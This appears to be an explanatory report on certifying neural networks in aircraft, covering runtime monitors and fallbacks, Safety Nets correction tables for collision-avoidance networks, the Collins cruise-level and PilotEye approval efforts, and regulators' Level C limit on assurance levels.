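A small drone's safety system can protect people on the ground by sacrificing the aircraft. Airliners lack this option because it is acceptable only with nobody on board. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo project, ALAADy, in which a drone flies over unpopulated areas and the safety system ends the flight if the aircraft leaves them.

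Another example is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a conventional control function takes over, and the pilot can disconnect both. The conventional function and the pilot are both fallbacks, but the pilot counts as one only if they have enough time and information to act.

The fallback must also work in the conditions that made the network fail. ASTM allows it to use only data that have passed the input manager's checks. If a fallback needed the runway corners from the detector in order to climb away safely, it would be useless, because the system switches to it when those corners are wrong.

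### How false alarms and shared failures reduce the benefit

Let p be the chance that the network makes a dangerous error during a landing, m the chance that the monitor then misses it, a the chance that the monitor hands over to the fallback, and b the chance that the fallback leads to danger. Then

chance of danger ≈ p × m + a × b

Suppose the network makes a dangerous error in one landing in 1,000, and the monitor misses 1% of dangerous errors. If the fallback were perfect, the chance of danger per landing would be 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, a hundred times lower than without the monitor.

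Now suppose that a tenth of the network's errors happen in low sun, which also blinds the monitor. It misses all of those and 1% of the rest:

m = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

The chance of danger rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the earlier figure. Making the monitor ten times better in ordinary light would barely reduce it, because almost all the remaining danger comes from low sun.

False alarms add to the risk. If the monitor interrupts one landing in 20, and the fallback leads to danger once in 1,000 uses, false alarms add 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. The total risk is then about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, so the monitor makes the aircraft six times safer instead of a hundred times. The numbers are invented, but this example shows why an applicant cannot just multiply two failure rates.

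Failures are correlated when one component is more likely to fail because another has. Identical copies are the extreme case. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from the nuclear industry, where the main worry is software faults common to every copy and the established defence is to use different designs. Different designs help less than one might hope, since 27 independently written programs often failed together in one experiment. A different kind of sensor is a better defence than a second network on the same camera. Radar, for example, can't be dazzled by the sun, although it has its own weaknesses.

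Engineers can measure the correlation between the network's failures and the monitor's by collecting cases in which the network fails and counting how many the monitor misses. If the monitor catches all of 300 independent failures, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of them in general. But if the network fails once in 1,000 landings, collecting 300 failures would take about 300,000 landings.

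### Safety Nets

A collision-avoidance network that replaces a table too large for avionics memory can be monitored unusually well, because the table contains the right answer for every listed situation and engineers can use it to find the network's errors before flight. A Safety Net is a small table, stored beside the network, that holds the correct answers for the situations the network gets wrong. During flight, a program checks this table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

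Christensen and colleagues describe the earlier version, which Damour and colleagues published in 2021. Damour and colleagues divided the possible situations into boxes with edges at the table's listed values. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that every advisory the network could give was consistent with the table. They used a fast method first, then slower solvers, including Reluplex, on the boxes it left undecided. Any box without a proof went into the Safety Net.

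This guarantee covers every point inside a box, but the verification covered only part of the problem. It fixed both aircraft's speeds and included only situations with no time left before the loss of vertical separation, which reduced the problem to 304,000 boxes. The networks matched the table in about 95% of cases. The stored corrections took up less than 200 kilobytes, while the networks took up 122 megabytes or more.

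Christensen and colleagues instead ran their networks on every grid point, meaning every combination of input values listed in the table, and stored each wrong answer. They used HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the simplified public systems for turns and for climbs and descents. Memorising the data is normally a fault, but these networks only have to reproduce a known table, so the team trained and tested them on the same complete data.

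The best of many designs, each trained five times, had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons. Training the networks to choose the best advisory instead of reproducing every advisory's score also helped. For smaller networks, this cut the typical share of wrong answers at least tenfold.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
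| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Size of the table of errors | 1.5 MB | 221.4 MB |
| Total size | 4.8 MB | 222.8 MB |

The combined systems give the table's answer at every grid point. Each answer takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a workstation, and the aircraft needs one answer per second. Christensen and colleagues report that the horizontal system is almost three orders of magnitude smaller than the four gigabytes ACAS X needs, and that the vertical system is more than one order of magnitude smaller.

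That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the four-gigabyte table covers far more situations than these simplified systems do. Listing the best advisory at each of the simplified systems' grid points, at one byte per point, would take about 2 megabytes for HorizontalCAS and 35 for VerticalCAS, less than the Safety Net in each case. A more compact format could shrink the VerticalCAS Safety Net to an estimated 20 megabytes, smaller than its list, but the HorizontalCAS networks alone would still be larger than the HorizontalCAS list.

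Safety Nets could be more useful at full scale, where a plain list of corrections would be very large. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one part of a full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion grid points, compared with 53,792 for one HorizontalCAS network. If a network were still wrong on 0.35% of those points and each correction took five bytes, the corrections would need 21 megabytes. Forty such parts would need 840 megabytes, more than the 512 available in the flight management computer that Christensen and colleagues use for comparison. A network for the full problem could also be wrong on a larger share of points.

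Another limit is that the Safety Net rounds inputs that fall between grid points. If the table lists distances of 1,000 and 1,200 feet, an aircraft at 1,090 feet gets the answer for 1,000. The original systems blend the scores of neighbouring points, so they may give a different advisory. Rounding makes the Safety Net predictable everywhere, but matching the table at the grid points does not show that the rounded answers prevent collisions. Showing that would still require checking complete encounters, as Bak and Tran did for their rounded system.

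Finally, the method needs a complete reference table, which a runway detector lacks. It also copies any mistake in the table perfectly.

Within these limits, Safety Nets satisfy the argument's premises better than any camera monitor, because the errors are known in advance, the correction is immediate, and the fallback is the answer the designers wanted. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets EASA's objective for a bound on generalisation (LM-04), since the generalisation gap is zero at every permitted input. They also point out that a poor network makes the correction table bigger but doesn't make the system less correct.

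### Whether a monitor lowers the network's assurance level

ASTM's approach would let the guarded network have no assurance level and would assign the level to the components around it instead. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the network's function needs Level A, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet Level A. The draft standards for machine learning do not prevent this as long as those components are conventional software. If the monitor is itself a network, it is subject to the same restriction as the network it guards.

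Conventional guidance also gives some credit for architecture. Under ARP4754B, if a catastrophe requires independent errors in two parts, one part can be Level A and the other Level C. A Level C network with a Level A monitor could qualify only if engineers can show that the two are independent.

Regulators have been more cautious about trained networks. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA allows no reduction in level simply because a machine-learning component is part of a larger system. The FAA took the same position on Collins's altitude function. Neither position specifically addresses an independent monitor, so an applicant could still propose one and ask for credit, but cannot assume that it will lower the network's level. ASTM noted in 2021 that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions. The FAA-sponsored *Safety Assurance for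 Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, which assessed runtime assurance, still calls for better ways to manage uncertainty in the models.

This caution is reasonable for cameras. Giving the network a lower level would make the safety case depend more on the monitor, and the monitors tested on runway images missed about half the errors. The case for a lower level is much stronger for a system with a few numerical inputs and a precise check, such as a terrain map or a complete reference table.

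## What has been approved, and the limit on assurance levels

In autumn 2026, the best-documented regulatory success for a neural network in the cockpit was still an agreement between Collins Aerospace and the FAA on how to show that a small network for suggesting cruise altitudes meets the rules. The makers of a camera system that spots other aircraft had applied for approval to install it, but the expected approval date kept getting later.

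### Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function

An airliner's most fuel-efficient altitude changes with its weight, the wind and the temperature. The Recommended Cruise Level function suggests a good altitude to the pilot. According to Evans (2025) in *Certifying the Future*, Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that this capability was not new. The company's aim was to test the certification path.

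The function is a favourable test case for a network because conventional software can already do the calculation, though more slowly, and can supply reference answers for as many simulated flights as the engineers want. Developers of a runway detector, by contrast, have to mark the right answers on images of real or simulated landings.

Collins and the FAA rated the function Level D because it only gives advice and the pilot always decides. A poor suggestion might waste fuel or give the crew a little extra work. Level D also avoids much of the conflict between DO-178C and neural networks, because the standard doesn't call for low-level requirements or structural coverage at that level.

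According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the white paper Collins submitted covered the network's design and intended use, how Collins collected and selected the training data, and test results for accuracy, reliability and criteria specific to the function.

Ford said that Collins worked directly with the FAA for more than a year. This work produced an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, which records how this evidence can satisfy the airworthiness requirements. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment.

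An agreed means of compliance defines what a manufacturer must show. Before approving a product, the FAA must also find that the manufacturer has shown it for a specific version of the equipment, and installing that equipment in an aircraft requires separate approval. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the project demonstrates that new machine-learning algorithms can be certified under existing processes, and Ford said that Collins had proved it could be done. Both statements go slightly further than the issue paper. Neither account reports that the FAA has authorised equipment containing the network or that an airline is using it, and both rely on people who work for Collins.

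### A runway sign classifier argued to Level C

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) argues that a neural network that reads airport signs from camera images could meet the objectives for Level C. An earlier version of the classifier met those for Level D. The paper builds on *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), which considered only networks that developers train before installation and then freeze.

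By Rushby's count, the step from D to C adds more objectives than any other step between neighbouring levels, roughly doubling the total. It adds statement coverage, which provides little evidence about a network, so the researchers relied on assurance techniques made for machine learning and on architectural mitigation, which means designing a system so that an error in one part does not cause a failure by itself. For instance, a system can compare the outputs of two networks with different designs. How much this helps depends on how often both networks are wrong together.

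The classifier could show signs to the pilot, trigger a warning or automatic braking when the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission, or help control an aircraft that taxis by itself. The researchers think this last use could need Level B or A, depending on the category of aircraft. The same network could serve all three purposes, so its assurance level depends on how the aircraft uses its output.

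The study shows that engineers can write a Level C argument for a camera network largely within the existing framework. It does not show that a regulator would accept the argument, because this was a research exercise and not an application for approval. It also describes no route to Level B or A for the autonomous version.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) sets a numerical target for a similar system, a Level C runway detector that may fail in at most one approach in 10,000. By the 3/p rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure, which is a large but feasible test. For a one-hour flight with one approach, the target equals 10⁻⁴ failures per flight hour. On a large aeroplane, that is ten times the usual limit for a major failure condition, so the rest of the system would have to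 catch most of the detector's failures.

The developers trained the detector on every runway where it would be used, an approach they call healthy overfitting. This makes generalisation easier because the detector only has to find runways it was trained on, though it must still find them in new weather and light, or after repainting.

### Traffic detection and its slipping dates

PilotEye uses cameras and a neural network to look for other aircraft, birds and drones near a light aircraft. It is most useful for traffic that does not broadcast its position, such as many gliders. Daedalean supplies the network, and the American company Avidyne supplies the avionics hardware and experience in certifying traffic systems.

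The product was developed alongside Daedalean's research with EASA. The first joint study appeared in March 2020, and the second, which used traffic detection as its example, ran from July 2020 to May 2021. Cima and colleagues also examined whether graphics processors could comply with EASA's guidance for airborne hardware, and identified several challenges. These challenges matter for a camera product because its network needs a fast computer that regulators will accept.

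Aviation Today (2021) reported that the two companies had begun test flights in a Cessna 180 in 2019 and were ready to prepare PilotEye for certification. In December 2021 Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. *Behind the Scenes*, from Future Transport News, says EASA was to validate the application at the same time.

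According to Daedalean's own timeline, the FAA then wrote an issue paper and EASA wrote a Certification Review Item. The timeline lists certifying a specific application as the next step. Bas Gouverneur, who heads Daedalean, told Scerri in 2025 that the company had developed a certification method with both authorities. PilotEye had therefore reached roughly the same stage as Collins's altitude function, but with a harder task and a higher assurance level.

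AIN (2025) reported in May that Daedalean had also applied to EASA for approval of a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, which it planned to introduce with the Brazilian operator Helisul. A more promotional AIN article in June gave Level C as the target for both products. This level seems reasonable for a system that supplements the pilot's own lookout and existing traffic equipment. If the system misses a glider, the pilot is no worse off than without it, unless trust in the system has made the pilot look outside less often.

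The predicted date of the first approval moved back repeatedly. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, expected it in early 2025. Sampson, who edits a magazine on aerospace testing, later reported that Daedalean's first product should reach the market at the end of 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected EASA's first formal approvals by then. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, then said that a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. CAPA does not name the product, but Daedalean's two systems are the obvious candidates.

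That approval probably did not happen on time. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA listed its recent work on AI without mentioning an approved airborne product, and described AI as "already being explored" for helping aircrew. EASA could have left out an approval, but the first of its kind would have been an obvious thing to include. Military & Aerospace Electronics also treats the certification of safety-critical AI as an unsolved problem.

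Aerospace Testing International reports that the drone maker Destinus has completed its purchase of Daedalean and intends to continue the company's civil work while speeding up defence uses. It is not clear whether the sale affected the certification schedule.

None of these accounts names another approved airborne network from 2025 or 2026. Other companies have working prototypes. Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, uses machine learning for obstacle detection, terrain awareness and navigation without satellites. Evans reports that a Joby aircraft stopped by itself for an unexpected object on a taxiway. This shows that the function can work, but approval would need evidence of how often it fails.

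### The limit at Level C

The draft joint standard applies only up to Level C. Engineers still begin with a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is Level A or B. Similarly, EASA will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning constituents contain no Level A or B items and were trained offline by supervised learning.

Together these limits exclude trained networks from functions such as landing an airliner in fog. They affect light aircraft less, because regulators often accept a lower assurance level for the same function on those aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's case-by-case approach has no fixed maximum level.

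EASA's 2026 announcement of the proposed third issue of its concept paper describes new techniques and more autonomous systems. Neither it nor the September conference paper announces a higher limit on assurance levels. SAE International and EUROCAE plan a second issue of the joint standard that will include reinforcement learning, but their presentation gives no date for covering Levels A and B. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) still lists the first issue as planned for the end of 2026, so the limit in that issue could in principle change before publication.

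EASA's proposal on net safety benefit could indirectly ease the limit, because its one-step reduction might bring a Level B function down to Level C. It would not help with a Level A function, because one step down is still Level B. According to mefby, an EASA governance board would judge each claim of net safety benefit.

### Whether the reasons hold up

The joint committee's stated reason for the limit is that engineers have little experience of how trained networks fail in aircraft. It wants to keep that uncertainty away from functions whose failure would be most dangerous. This is a good argument for starting with functions that do less harm when they fail, but it does not explain why the limit should be at level C instead of B or D, or when it should rise. Wes Ryan, a former FAA certification specialist who moderated Ford's panel, pointed out that fly-by-wire controls and satellite navigation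 also faced uncertainty until someone certified the first version.

Bezzecchi and colleagues give limited operational experience as a second reason for EASA's position. This reason is partly circular, because the limit prevents networks from gaining experience in the functions it excludes them from. Systems at Levels C and D can provide some experience, but not enough to establish the failure rates that more critical functions need. If 1,000 light aircraft with traffic detectors each flew 100 hours a year, supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 300 years. Service experience is more useful for revealing unexpected kinds of failure, but it transfers poorly between functions. Years of good altitude advice would reveal little about how a camera network handles glare.

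The lack of accepted assurance techniques is the best reason for the limit. Christensen and colleagues cite a review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural constraints each satisfy only some certification objectives.

The limits of testing also support a boundary near Level C, because a company can realistically test for a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour but hardly for 10⁻⁷. A camera network known to make occasional errors cannot make up for the missing test evidence the way conventional software does, so the limit is about right for such networks.

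The committee presents the restriction to supervised learning as a way to prevent learning in flight, but developers can also freeze a network trained by reinforcement learning. A better reason for the restriction is that reinforcement learning has no labelled answers, which makes the network's error harder to define and measure.

### Small networks that engineers can check completely

The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), a trade body, wants regulators to judge AI by its role in the whole system. A fixed limit on assurance levels conflicts with this approach in one respect, because it excludes neural networks from Level A regardless of their evidence, even though conventional software can qualify with enough evidence.

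The objection is strongest for small networks with a finite list of inputs. The networks that Christensen and colleagues trained for the VerticalCAS collision-avoidance system have 36.5 million permitted inputs and compute each answer in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so a workstation could check every answer in about an hour. An ordinary program with two 32-bit inputs could be approved at Level A even though it has too many possible inputs to test them all.

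Christensen and colleagues also describe an earlier assurance case for a version of ACAS Xu that combined networks with a table of corrections. The case was based on treating the original table as the specification, so that exact agreement with it amounts to exhaustive testing against the requirements. An adequate technique already exists for systems like this and lacks only regulators' acceptance.

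Supporters of the limit can reply that a complete check of the network leaves other questions open. The table may contain mistakes, rounding the inputs may cause errors between grid points, and the installed computer may give different answers from the workstation. These problems would also affect a conventional program that used the same table, and engineers can address them by carefully validating the requirements, simulating whole encounters and testing on the installed computer.

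A more practical reply is that a simple limit is easy to apply. A company knows before it spends any money whether its function qualifies, and the regulator does not have to argue about which networks are small enough. But a narrow exception could be nearly as clear if it required a finite list of permitted inputs, a correct answer for each one and a complete check of the installed code. No camera network would qualify, because even a 640 by 480 greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has about 10⁷⁴⁰,⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, which is too many to check.

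Waiting also does little harm at present, because few functions have a complete table of correct answers, and engineers can sometimes install the table itself. The committee therefore has a fair reason not to delay the first issue of the standard while it drafts an exception. The same argument is weaker when applied to an individual applicant who has done the complete check, and EASA could consider such a case under a special condition.

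For camera systems above Level C, an applicant would need a different kind of argument. Paul and colleagues use an approach called Overarching Properties in their FAA-sponsored study of a Level A runway alignment system. It replaces a fixed list of objectives with a direct argument that the intended behaviour is right, that the product carries it out, and that anything else the product does is acceptably safe. The last claim is the hardest to show for a camera network because it requires evidence about behaviour that nobody specified.
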